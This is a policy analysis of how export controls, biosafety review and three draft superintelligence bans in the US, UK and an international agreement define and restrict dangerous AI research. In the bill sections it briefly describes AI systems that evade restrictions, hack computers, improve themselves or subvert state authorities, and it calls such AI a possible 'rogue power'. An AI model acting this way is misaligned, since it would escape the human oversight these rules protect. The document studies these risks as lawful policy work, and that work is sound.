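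Treasury published its proposed rules, a new part 851, on 22 October 2026. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) reports that they would prohibit investment in covered companies that develop any "super intelligence system". "Super intelligence" is again the administration's new name for AI in general. Rhodium Group says the definition includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots and self-driving cars. The prohibition would apply to both versions of the Hangzhou company's assistant and to a translation app.

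The ban would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would leave out many financial investments, such as stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). The Noematrix investment was large enough to be covered, and a similar one would be prohibited under the proposal instead of requiring notification. The proposal would also add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered.

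Rhodium attributes the change to AI advancing too quickly for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. A fixed compute threshold does become outdated, because ordinary models grow until many of them exceed it. This explains why Treasury would give up on the compute threshold, but not why it evidently thought the use test, which doesn't depend on a benchmark, was not enough on its own.

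Treasury took a similar approach to biotechnology. According to Rhodium, officials had hesitated to include it because they did not know how to define sensitive investments. The proposal would prohibit investment in a wide range of biotechnology work, from drug compounds to biofuels, mostly without technical limits.

The ban would still apply only to investors who knew certain facts, mainly that a company develops AI and has the relevant ties to China or another listed country. Those facts are much easier to establish than what the company plans to do with its models. The United States can accept such a broad ban because it restricts only investment in rival countries. A ban on all AI research at home would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence rule meant to leave ordinary work alone.

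Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026 and must issue final rules by 13 March 2027. Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) notes that part 850 stays in force until then and that the new rules would not apply to earlier deals.

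## The bird-flu papers and the exemption for scientific research

Investment rules restrict money and the chip rules mostly restrict hardware, but a superintelligence rule might also have to restrict research findings, which governments have much less experience of licensing. In the best-known attempt, the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence in 2012 before he sent a paper on bird flu to an American journal. According to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017), nobody in Europe had needed a licence for that purpose before. Two Dutch courts later considered the case, but neither gave a lasting answer on whether he had needed one.

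### Flu that spread between ferrets

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Nearly all of them had caught it from infected birds, and virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread from person to person. Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), studied the question in ferrets, whose airways resemble human ones.

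The team found that three mutations were enough for the virus to attach to cells in the nose and windpipe. The researchers then repeatedly passed it from the nose of a sick ferret to the nose of a healthy one. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that two further mutations appeared along the way and that the virus could then travel through the air. None of the ferrets that caught it through the air died, and virologists disagreed about how contagious or deadly it would be in people.

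Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*. A team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had done similar work and sent its own paper to *Nature*. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. The board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the work.

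Experts convened by the World Health Organization disagreed in February 2012 and called for full publication, because the findings could help countries spot dangerous strains early. The board met again in March to consider revised papers and changed its mind, voting 12 to 6 to let Fouchier's paper appear with some clarifications.

### A licence to publish

Many Dutch officials would have liked to block the paper, but no law let them do so directly. According to slides from an August 2015 UN meeting, posted online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2021), the government saw an export licence as the only instrument available. In March 2012, ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that anyone sending the virus or detailed information about it outside the EU needed a licence.

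Fouchier refused at first. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he said in April, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. The maximum penalty for publishing without a licence was six years in prison or a €78,000 fine. He applied under protest on 24 April, and the government granted the licence three days later, without conditions. *Science* published the paper in June.

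Both sides accepted that H5N1 and the technology for developing or producing it were on the EU's list of dual-use items. The licence requirement therefore applied whatever Fouchier intended and whoever was going to read the paper, and the government did not need a catch-all control. Under a catch-all, he would have had a strong defence, since he knew of no weapons programme that planned to use his results. The case tested the exemption for research, and a superintelligence rule would probably need some kind of exemption too.

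### What the two courts decided

The regulation then in force exempted listed technology that came from "basic scientific research" or was already "in the public domain". Fouchier claimed both exemptions. He argued that his team wanted to understand the genetic principles that let flu spread through the air, and that other scientists had already published every method it used.

The Dutch government conceded that the overall aim might be fundamental but argued that the individual experiments had practical goals, such as finding out which mutations would make the virus airborne. This disagreement would come up constantly in AI. A researcher might describe a project as an attempt to understand how neural networks generalise, while each experiment in it is meant to raise a model's score on a programming test.

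On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that judges should read the exemptions narrowly, because the regulation's main purpose was to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It found that making the virus transmissible between mammals was a practical goal, so the work was not basic scientific research. The court added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, since that would undermine the country's duty to prevent proliferation.

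The court also rejected the claim about the public domain. The methods were known, but the team had made choices that led to new results, and the court took the interest of *Science* as a sign of their novelty. Charatsis notes in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that the judges accepted that licensing could delay science and restrict access to findings, but thought monitoring dangerous work mattered more. Fouchier complained that no other EU country would have asked for a licence, which the judges dismissed as hypothetical.

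Erasmus appealed, and in mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the 2013 ruling without deciding whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Fouchier had received his licence without conditions, so a ruling could not have benefited him. The judges said the government should never have considered his formal objection and the Haarlem court should never have heard the case.

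The Dutch government carried on as before. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid* (2015), the health minister answered that the ruling left the export control system intact and that researchers had to check before publishing whether they needed a licence. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, told Arms Control Law that scientists generally assumed the same. To settle the legal question, a researcher would have to go to court before applying for a licence or after being refused one, and then wait perhaps years to publish. Few scientists would accept that, so the question may stay open for a long time.

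### Licensing a paper in practice

When a company exports an oven, the exporter and the destination are clear, but with a scientific paper neither is obvious. The author sends the paper to an editor, who sends it to reviewers in several countries, and eventually anyone can read it. Charatsis observes that officials could treat either the author or the editor as the exporter, and that neither can keep a published article from readers in particular countries. The Dutch authorities treated Fouchier as the exporter and publication in a journal as the end use.

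The journal's location also mattered. Van der Bruggen thought a scientist who published in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although the article would be available abroad within minutes. Fouchier had already described his first results to an audience in Malta.

The number of papers needing a license could grow quickly. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens. AI researchers publish far more than that, and a licensing office would have to read their papers closely to judge what the research might lead to.

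Officials ruling on an application also had to either let the paper go to the whole world or stop it. Enemark proposed a third option, a permit to send the findings to a list of named scientists who need them. The government would also pass the findings to all members of the Biological Weapons Convention, so that none of them suspected a secret weapons programme. The idea might suit a dangerous AI method that safety researchers needed to study. Such a permit would do less for the inventors' careers than ordinary publication, as Enemark admits, and the list would have to be short enough for the method to stay secret.

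The Dutch government stepped in only after the virus had been made and the paper finished. Ministers conceded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012) that they had no policy for handling dual-use research when scientists applied for funding, did the work or published it. The Dutch academy recommended a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any stage, but the government rejected this in 2014, saying its own offices had enough expertise. Timing would matter even more for superintelligence than it did for flu, because if the danger lies in building the system, requiring a licence only for publication would be too late to prevent it.

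### The EU exemptions

The EU replaced its regulation in 2021 but kept both exemptions. The new regulation still defines basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), a non-binding guide for universities and other research organisations, suggests two ways to judge whether a result qualifies.

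One is the technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised for how close a technology is to practical use. Results from levels 1 and 2, where researchers observe basic principles and form a concept, generally count as basic research. Levels 3 and 4, which cover proof of concept and laboratory testing, need a case-by-case decision. Results from higher levels do not qualify.

A mathematical explanation of why large networks learn would presumably be at level 1, and a coding assistant on sale to the public at level 9. A new training method that has worked on small models would be at level 3 or 4, where the guide gives no firm answer. Much of the AI research that worries people is probably of this kind. A low level also does not show that a dangerous system is far away, because a developer can sometimes take a method from a small model to a very large one mainly by spending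 more money.

The other indicator is industry funding. Research paid for by a company is less likely to be basic research, because the sponsor usually wants a product and may ask to review papers before publication. Companies fund much of the most advanced AI research, so this indicator would count against a large part of the field, including work on safety.

Information is in the public domain if someone has already made it available without restrictions on passing it on. Planning to publish is not enough. The Commission warns that a scientist who releases controlled technology without a licence, for example as open-source software, could break the law by doing so. Once the technology is public, other people can use it freely.

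Both exemptions apply only to listed items. Under a catch-all, therefore, a scientist who was aware that a foreign weapons programme would use her findings could not claim an exemption by calling them basic research. A superintelligence rule written as a catch-all would also have no research exemption unless its drafters added one.

### The American exclusions

American law had reached the opposite result on papers like Fouchier's before he wrote his. Under official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a scientist who wants to send a paper on controlled technology to a foreign journal needs no licence, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question".

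Two sections of the EAR now deal with this. Section 734.7 excludes published information, including anything posted on a website open to the public. According to the eCFR, it also excludes a manuscript, dataset or algorithm submitted to a journal with the intention that it will become public if accepted. However, some published encryption software stays under control unless it meets further conditions, and so do certain files for 3D-printing guns. Officials have therefore been willing to control particular kinds of published code.

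Section 734.8 excludes what the EAR call fundamental research. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The aim of the work is irrelevant, so an engineer with an entirely practical goal can qualify if she is free to publish.

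A sponsor may check a paper to protect a patent or remove its own confidential data without the research losing the exclusion. If the government can withhold permission to publish, the research is not excluded, at least until the authors have met the government's conditions. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so if a company lends a university its controlled software for a fundamental research project, the software stays under control.

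The two systems would treat AI research very differently, as the table shows. It assumes that the method in question would otherwise be controlled.

| Exemption | Method the inventors plan to publish | Method a company keeps secret |
|---|---|---|
| EU, basic scientific research | Exempt only if the work had no specific practical aim | Exempt only if the work had no specific practical aim |
| EU, public domain | Controlled until someone has made it public | Controlled |
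| US, published information | Exempt once submitted or posted | Controlled |
| US, fundamental research | Exempt | Controlled |

The American exclusions would exempt a great deal from a superintelligence rule. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in an openly available paper. The exclusions would have protected that paper, and they would protect an openly published successor to the transformer. They would also protect a finished model if its developer posted it online for anyone to download.

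Exempting published information makes sense in ordinary export control, because a government cannot keep information from one country when everyone else can read it. Charatsis still finds the logic odd, since a company's wish to protect its secrets is little evidence of whether they are dangerous, and an openly published result can be very dangerous. The mismatch is worse for superintelligence, because a laboratory could escape the rule by publishing its method to the whole world, which is the outcome the rule's supporters would fear most. In practice the gap may be narrower, because the leading companies keep many of their training methods secret, and the rule would still cover those.

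Secrecy causes a different problem for safety testing. AI companies check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and often hire foreign experts to do it. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that the companies' confidential test results generally fall outside both exclusions. Showing a controlled result to a foreign colleague counts as an export, so the company may need a licence. Companies can share some biological information with colleagues from Australia Group countries without one. In other cases, a licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks.

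Bloomfield and colleagues also worry about the US-person controls, because a tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might seem to be assisting in the design of a weapon. They think the rule should not apply to good-faith testing, but BIS had not confirmed this. OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for a general authorisation to run such tests.

The same thing could easily happen under a superintelligence rule. A team that measures how well a model can improve itself produces results that a responsible company would not publish. If the drafters copied the American exclusions, that team could need a licence while a team publishing a better training method would not. The drafters would have to exempt safety testing separately and stop developers from relabelling ordinary work as safety testing.

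### Controls on conduct and freedom of speech

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish would also raise a problem under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. In their piece for CSET, Weinstein and Wolf argued that controls on US persons avoid this problem because they restrict what a person does rather than the information or software that the person releases.

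The encryption cases of the 1990s give some reason to doubt this. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it. He sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge in San Francisco held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint.

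The government moved licensing of most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. In May 1999 a federal appeal court ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, that they faced no firm deadline, and that applicants had no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court. A superintelligence rule that let officials stop a paper by sending a letter would have much the same defects.

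Bernstein's case did not settle the matter, though people often cite it as if it had. The appeal court withdrew its opinion later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and a judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. In a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another federal appeal court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but it sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the export rules were lawful. A judge in Washington had meanwhile upheld controls on a disk of encryption code, even though the government allowed free export of a book containing the same code in print.

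Weinstein and Wolf could answer that these disputes were all about releasing code, while their argument is about helping someone. The Supreme Court addressed that distinction in 2010 in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a case about the federal law that makes it a crime to give foreign terrorist groups "material support", including training and expert advice. The government argued that it was only regulating conduct. The Court disagreed and applied a more demanding test, because the challengers wanted to give their support by speaking.

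The law passed that test. The court stressed that the law covered only support coordinated with or directed by foreign groups the government had named, and left people free to say what they liked independently. The court also said it was not suggesting that Congress could extend the same ban to domestic organisations.

The claim that controls on conduct raise no free-speech issue is therefore too strong, at least when the support consists of explaining something. The claim holds up well for an engineer who repairs a machine in a Chinese chip factory, less well for a scientist who describes a training method to a laboratory over the phone, and even less well if both are in California. A restriction on building a system, such as running a training job on thousands of chips, would be less open to a free-speech challenge than a restriction on what people write or say about how to build one. But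 it would leave the papers unrestricted, and they can provide some of the most useful help a laboratory could get.

### Harm that experts can reasonably anticipate

The US government responded to the flu papers by building a system for reviewing risky biology while the work was still being planned or carried out, rather than by using export controls. The National Research Council had already recommended such reviews in a 2004 report, which listed seven kinds of experiments that deserved them, including those that make a pathogen more transmissible or change which species it infects.

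The first policy came out in March 2012, while the board was still considering Fouchier's paper. It covered research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to do serious and widespread harm. The researchers' intentions did not matter. Because almost any biology could be misused somehow, the policy limited the test to 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and seven types of experiment. Reviewers checked a project against these lists before using their judgement.

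This was a condition of funding, not a criminal law. Federal agencies reviewed the projects they paid for, and a second policy in 2014 required institutions that took federal money for life sciences research to set up their own review committees. Neither policy covered a company that took no such money. The same gap would be a serious weakness in rules for AI, because the leading developers rely mostly on private investors and customers.

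Flu researchers had voluntarily stopped some of this work in January 2012, at first for 60 days, and started again about a year later. In October 2014 the government paused new federal funding for certain experiments expected to make flu and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a special review for projects that officials could reasonably anticipate would create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

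A revision in May 2024 combined these policies, extended them to many more pathogens, and defined "reasonably anticipated." An outcome meets the test if people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. They need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

This standard differs from the EAR definition of knowledge in two ways that matter for superintelligence. It requires only a "non-trivial" probability, which can be much lower than a "high" one. It also depends on what competent experts would expect rather than what one person was aware of, so it could cover a scientist with no opinion about where her research leads, which closes a gap in the knowledge test. The standard would also cover far more research, because many AI experts would put a non-trivial probability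 on current methods leading to superintelligence.

The revised policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had done so. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy. The order defines the dangerous work as research that could have significant consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. A team could fall under "seek" because of its aims, or under "achieve" because of a result that nobody expected. The word "achieve" makes compliance hard, because researchers cannot know before an experiment whether it will produce one of those outcomes.

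### How consistently people apply the test

The review of Fouchier's paper is a small piece of evidence about how experts apply such tests. The advisory board's first recommendation was unanimous, but the board reversed it about three months later. Charatsis thinks the revision mostly changed some wording and added more about the benefits. The board had also heard new arguments, including the World Health Organization's, so it had reasons to change its mind. But a third of its members still disagreed about a finished experiment with the results in front of them, and predicting the results of an experiment that has not started is harder.

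The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the special review of pandemic pathogens in January 2023. It found that the health department had given funding agencies no standard for deciding what was "reasonably anticipated", and recommended that the department write one. Agencies had sent only a handful of projects for review since 2017. Without a standard, nobody could tell whether this was because few projects were dangerous or because agencies read the phrase narrowly. The 2024 definition was partly a response to this criticism, but reviewers had little experience of using it when the executive order was issued.

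One disputed case involved research in Wuhan that the NIH funded through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. Scientists there put spike proteins from several bat coronaviruses onto another bat virus. The NIH had decided in advance that the special review did not apply, because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people. As a precaution, it required EcoHealth to report immediately if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In one experiment, mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The NIH said in October 2021 that the result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had failed to report it promptly, which EcoHealth denied.

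The reporting condition was sensible whatever one thinks of that dispute. The NIH did not have to rely entirely on a forecast, because a measurable result would trigger another review. Van der Bruggen made a similar point about Fouchier, whose team was surprised by its own success, and advised checking for dual-use risks throughout a project. An AI developer could have a similar duty to stop and report if a model did much better than expected on a test of its ability to do AI research.

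Scientists have criticized both how the test is defined and how it is applied. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* argues that reviewers need a more precise definition of which experiments should raise concern. Flu researchers write in *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* that cautious use of the oversight rules, together with public hostility to virology, prevents or deters studies of how the virus might evolve. These criticisms don't measure how often two reviewers would agree about the same proposal. But biologists still disagree about what to expect, even though they have lists of named pathogens and outcomes they can test in ferrets or mice. Reviewers of AI research would have no comparable list and no accepted test for how close a project is to superintelligence.

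## Three draft bans on superintelligence and what triggers them

Researchers, campaigners and lawmakers have nevertheless tried to write such a test in three draft bans, none of which is in force. In November 2025 a group of researchers published a draft international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A campaign group later drafted a ban for the UK, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress.

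Supporters of a ban want it to take effect before superintelligence exists. All three drafts therefore restrict things that come earlier, such as particular abilities, large training runs and certain kinds of research. They depend much less than the weapons rules on what a developer knows or intends, so they cover a good deal of ordinary AI work.

### The American bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, almost three weeks before they introduced it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence partly as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition included systems that someone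 could easily modify to reach that level.

OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If he was right, the summary's definition would already have covered a commercial product.

S. 5493, the bill introduced on 23 September, sets a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that it covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is no longer enough to meet the first test. Someone still has to decide which domains count and which people to compare the system with, since a model might know more tax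 law than almost everyone but less than a good tax lawyer.

The bill also bans systems well short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the magazine Reason, quotes the bill as defining a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. A company's internal use of such a system counts as deployment.

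The first trait on the list is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary also mentions a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

For a listed trait, prosecutors would only need to show that the system had the trait, not that anyone expected the system to lead to superintelligence. If the six traits are only examples, as Schlangen's description suggests, the words "could lead to" might also cover abilities that Congress never named. A great many improvements could lead to superintelligence, including better long-term memory.

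A third restriction depends on computing power. The bill would pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, the figure Treasury chose for its ban on investing in Chinese AI. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

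### Recklessness under the American bill

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. They compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

US export law also sets a maximum prison sentence of twenty years for an individual, but it requires prosecutors to prove that the person acted wilfully. Schlangen reports that the bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. In American criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

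Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the new version of a coding model she is training will greatly accelerate AI research, and she keeps training it. She would not have "knowledge" under the EAR, because one in five is not a high probability. A jury could still decide that a one-in-five chance was a substantial risk.

The engineer's risk depends on what the model can do, which she can test in her own laboratory. That makes the American bill easier to apply than a rule that depends on a customer's plans. But the bill also protects people doing ordinary work less, because the engineer can't defend herself by showing that she only wanted a better office product.

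### Would the bill ban models already in use?

Sanders says the leaders of the AI companies admit they are losing control of a dangerous technology. He compares the situation to a car racing towards a cliff, whose driver must "hit the brakes", not just ease off the accelerator. He also objects to letting a few chief executives write their own rules. Sanders's office says that under the sponsors' plan, the new agency would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

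Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that current models already have some of the listed traits. His best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in a press release that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are abilities on their list.

He also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen concedes that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

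A defender of the bill could reply that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it. That reading is possible but awkward for the sponsors, who have said that today's models can automate research. They might more plausibly say they meant to cover today's best models, since they want to halt advanced development now.

That answer works for the large developers but not for everyone else the ban would affect. A university that runs a capable coding model on its own computers possesses it, as does a software firm that uses the same model to fix billing errors. If the model can also automate AI research, neither could keep it, so the bill is a poor fit for dual-purpose research.

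Schlangen also complains that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, only once and doesn't define it. This matters because Casar pointed to the bill when an interviewer asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work. In November he called for a separate "skinny bill" on the subject, which he thought might attract Republican support. That bill would need to define the term.

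In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, objects to the ban itself more than its wording (Marcus, 2026). He supports a new agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban that the United States adopts alone. The sponsors want international agreements and would use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but American developers would have to stop before any other country had agreed to stop.

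### The British bill: a system that can defeat the state

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the UK bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a British ban as a first step towards an international one. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament as a private member's bill, which does not come from the government. Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes.

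ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that can cause serious damage to UK security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) as they do their work. The definition doesn't compare AI to people. The version Sobel introduced has almost the same wording.

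Sobel's speech to Parliament explains the choice. He said nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and described it as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize critical infrastructure. Given that fear, it makes sense to define superintelligence by whether the state could stop it. This definition also means the drafters don't have to decide what "nearly all cognitive tasks" means.

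But the definition covers some systems that few people would call superintelligent. A specialised hacking program that could shut down police and military networks might meet it, even if it could do nothing else. An AI scientist far better than any human might fall outside the definition if the police could switch it off. Developers also can't easily test whether a system could defeat the army, so most of the bill's practical effect comes from its rules on "precursors".

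### Resources, skills and accelerants

ControlAI divides precursors into three groups, and the Home Secretary could add to each by regulation:

- A precursor resource is a measurable and essential input to a process that materially contributes to superintelligence. The Home Secretary must include computing power from chips designed mainly for AI.
- A precursor skill is an ability that reasonably suggests a system is close to superintelligence. The initial four are attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons.
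- A precursor accelerant is a scientific or technological objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The initial one is automated AI research and development.

The bill has no compute threshold. Instead, companies that supply large amounts of computing power would have to keep records of who received it and report regularly to the government.

The skills count only if an AI system can exercise them "independently", with no meaningful human control over the important steps. A program that could break into a network with little help would have the attack skill, but one that drafts phishing emails for a human hacker would not. The financial skill covers a system that can independently run a profitable activity and use the money to buy services or equipment, so a successful automated share trader might have it.

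The definition of automated research also depends on human control. The AI must carry out a substantial part of the research and influence its aims, designs or methods in ways that nobody specified or approved before each material stage. Suppose an online shoe shop uses AI agents to improve its recommendation model. The shop may be pursuing a precursor accelerant if the agents choose and run the experiments while a manager reads a weekly summary, but probably is not if the manager approves the plan before each stage.

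Investigators could check this from the shop's records without asking what anyone thought about superintelligence. However, the test is a poor measure of danger. The shoe shop could break the law, while a leading laboratory could lawfully do far more powerful research if someone approved each stage. The rule would also achieve little unless that person understood what they were approving.

### Intent and recklessness in the British bill

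The first of the UK bill's two main development offences is intentionally engaging in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" superintelligence. Of the provisions in the three drafts, this one is closest to a ban on an end use. It would be easy to apply to a company whose internal plans describe superintelligence as the goal.

The bill extends the offence much further by automatically treating any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill as an activity designed to facilitate superintelligence. A security company with no interest in superintelligence could commit the offence by training a model to break into its clients' networks unaided and find their weaknesses. It could not argue that the work was meant to protect its clients, because the bill rules out intended benefits "of any kind" as a defence.

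ControlAI's draft also rules out the defence, for the intentional offence, that the activities were "an adjunct to research for other purposes". This would prevent a laboratory from hiding a superintelligence project inside a medical research programme, but it would also leave a team with a genuine medical purpose unprotected if part of its work is designed to improve a listed skill.

The second offence covers people who act with "reckless disregard" of the risk of developing superintelligence or helping others to do so. The risk must have been substantial, and the person must have failed to consider it properly, or gone ahead anyway, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

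English criminal law usually requires a reckless defendant to have been aware of the risk, so this standard is stricter than normal. It would cover a scientist who sincerely has no view about where her research leads, whom the EAR definition of knowledge might miss, because a court would ask what a reasonable colleague would have thought.

Two further provisions make recklessness easier to prove. If someone's work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the law presumes a substantial risk. Developers must also take precautions that the Home Secretary prescribes, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. Breaking these rules is enough to establish recklessness if the breach is connected to the risk, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

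This could be a serious problem for general-purpose models. A model that gets better at finding bugs in software may also get better at exploiting them, even if its developer only wanted it to write reliable code. The draft therefore requires the precautions to address abilities that carry over into a listed skill. It also requires the government to explain why its precautions are no stricter than the risk warrants. A developer that followed the precautions would be in a better position, but the draft does not guarantee that compliance is a complete defence.

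An individual convicted of either offence could receive a life sentence. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, which would cost a leading developer far more than the EAR's fixed civil fine. The court would also order the destruction of relevant models, code and research records, unless it needed them as evidence. Automated AI research would carry the same penalties, and prosecutors would have to prove only that the person did it intentionally, not that they had superintelligence in mind.

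Junior staff are at some risk too. Anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offence is treated as having committed it. To escape liability, an employee must show that they lacked intent, could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A programmer who did not know could still be liable if they could reasonably have found out or failed to take those steps.

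The Home Secretary would have to set up a system for people to report accidental results without fear of prosecution, provided they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. This would be useful for research with unexpected outcomes, and it resembles the NIH's reporting condition for EcoHealth.

### What suppliers know and when ministers can step in

ControlAI's British draft includes a knowledge test for suppliers that is closer to the one in export controls. Under the draft, a company that provides AI computing power must report to the government if it "knows or suspects" that a customer is using that power in connection with an offence. The Home Secretary must publish guidance on signs that should arouse suspicion, much like BIS's red flags.

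Suspicion is a lower standard than the EAR's knowledge standard, but the duty is also lighter. The supplier has to report the customer but does not have to decide whether the project needs a licence. This is close to the EU approach to catch-alls, but with a lower threshold.

The largest suppliers must also record what each customer intends to do with the computing power, "so far as is known to the provider". This wording doesn't require them to ask, so a cloud company could enter very little in its register unless the government's guidance treated a customer's silence as suspicious.

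The Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. The minister would need to believe that a precursor skill in one of the developer's systems was at or near a level posing a material risk to UK security. Like an "is informed" notice, the order would take effect regardless of what the developer previously knew. But the minister would have to state the evidence and consider less restrictive options. Commerce's critics complained that its June 2026 letter to Anthropic lacked that kind of explanation.

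### The draft international agreement

The British and American bills would both bind mainly domestic developers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt has to cover every country. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That estimate supports Marcus's worry about acting alone, although they draw a very different conclusion.

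They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They think nobody knows how to make very advanced AI share human values. A developer's good intentions would not solve that problem, so a rule based on intentions would miss much of what worries them.

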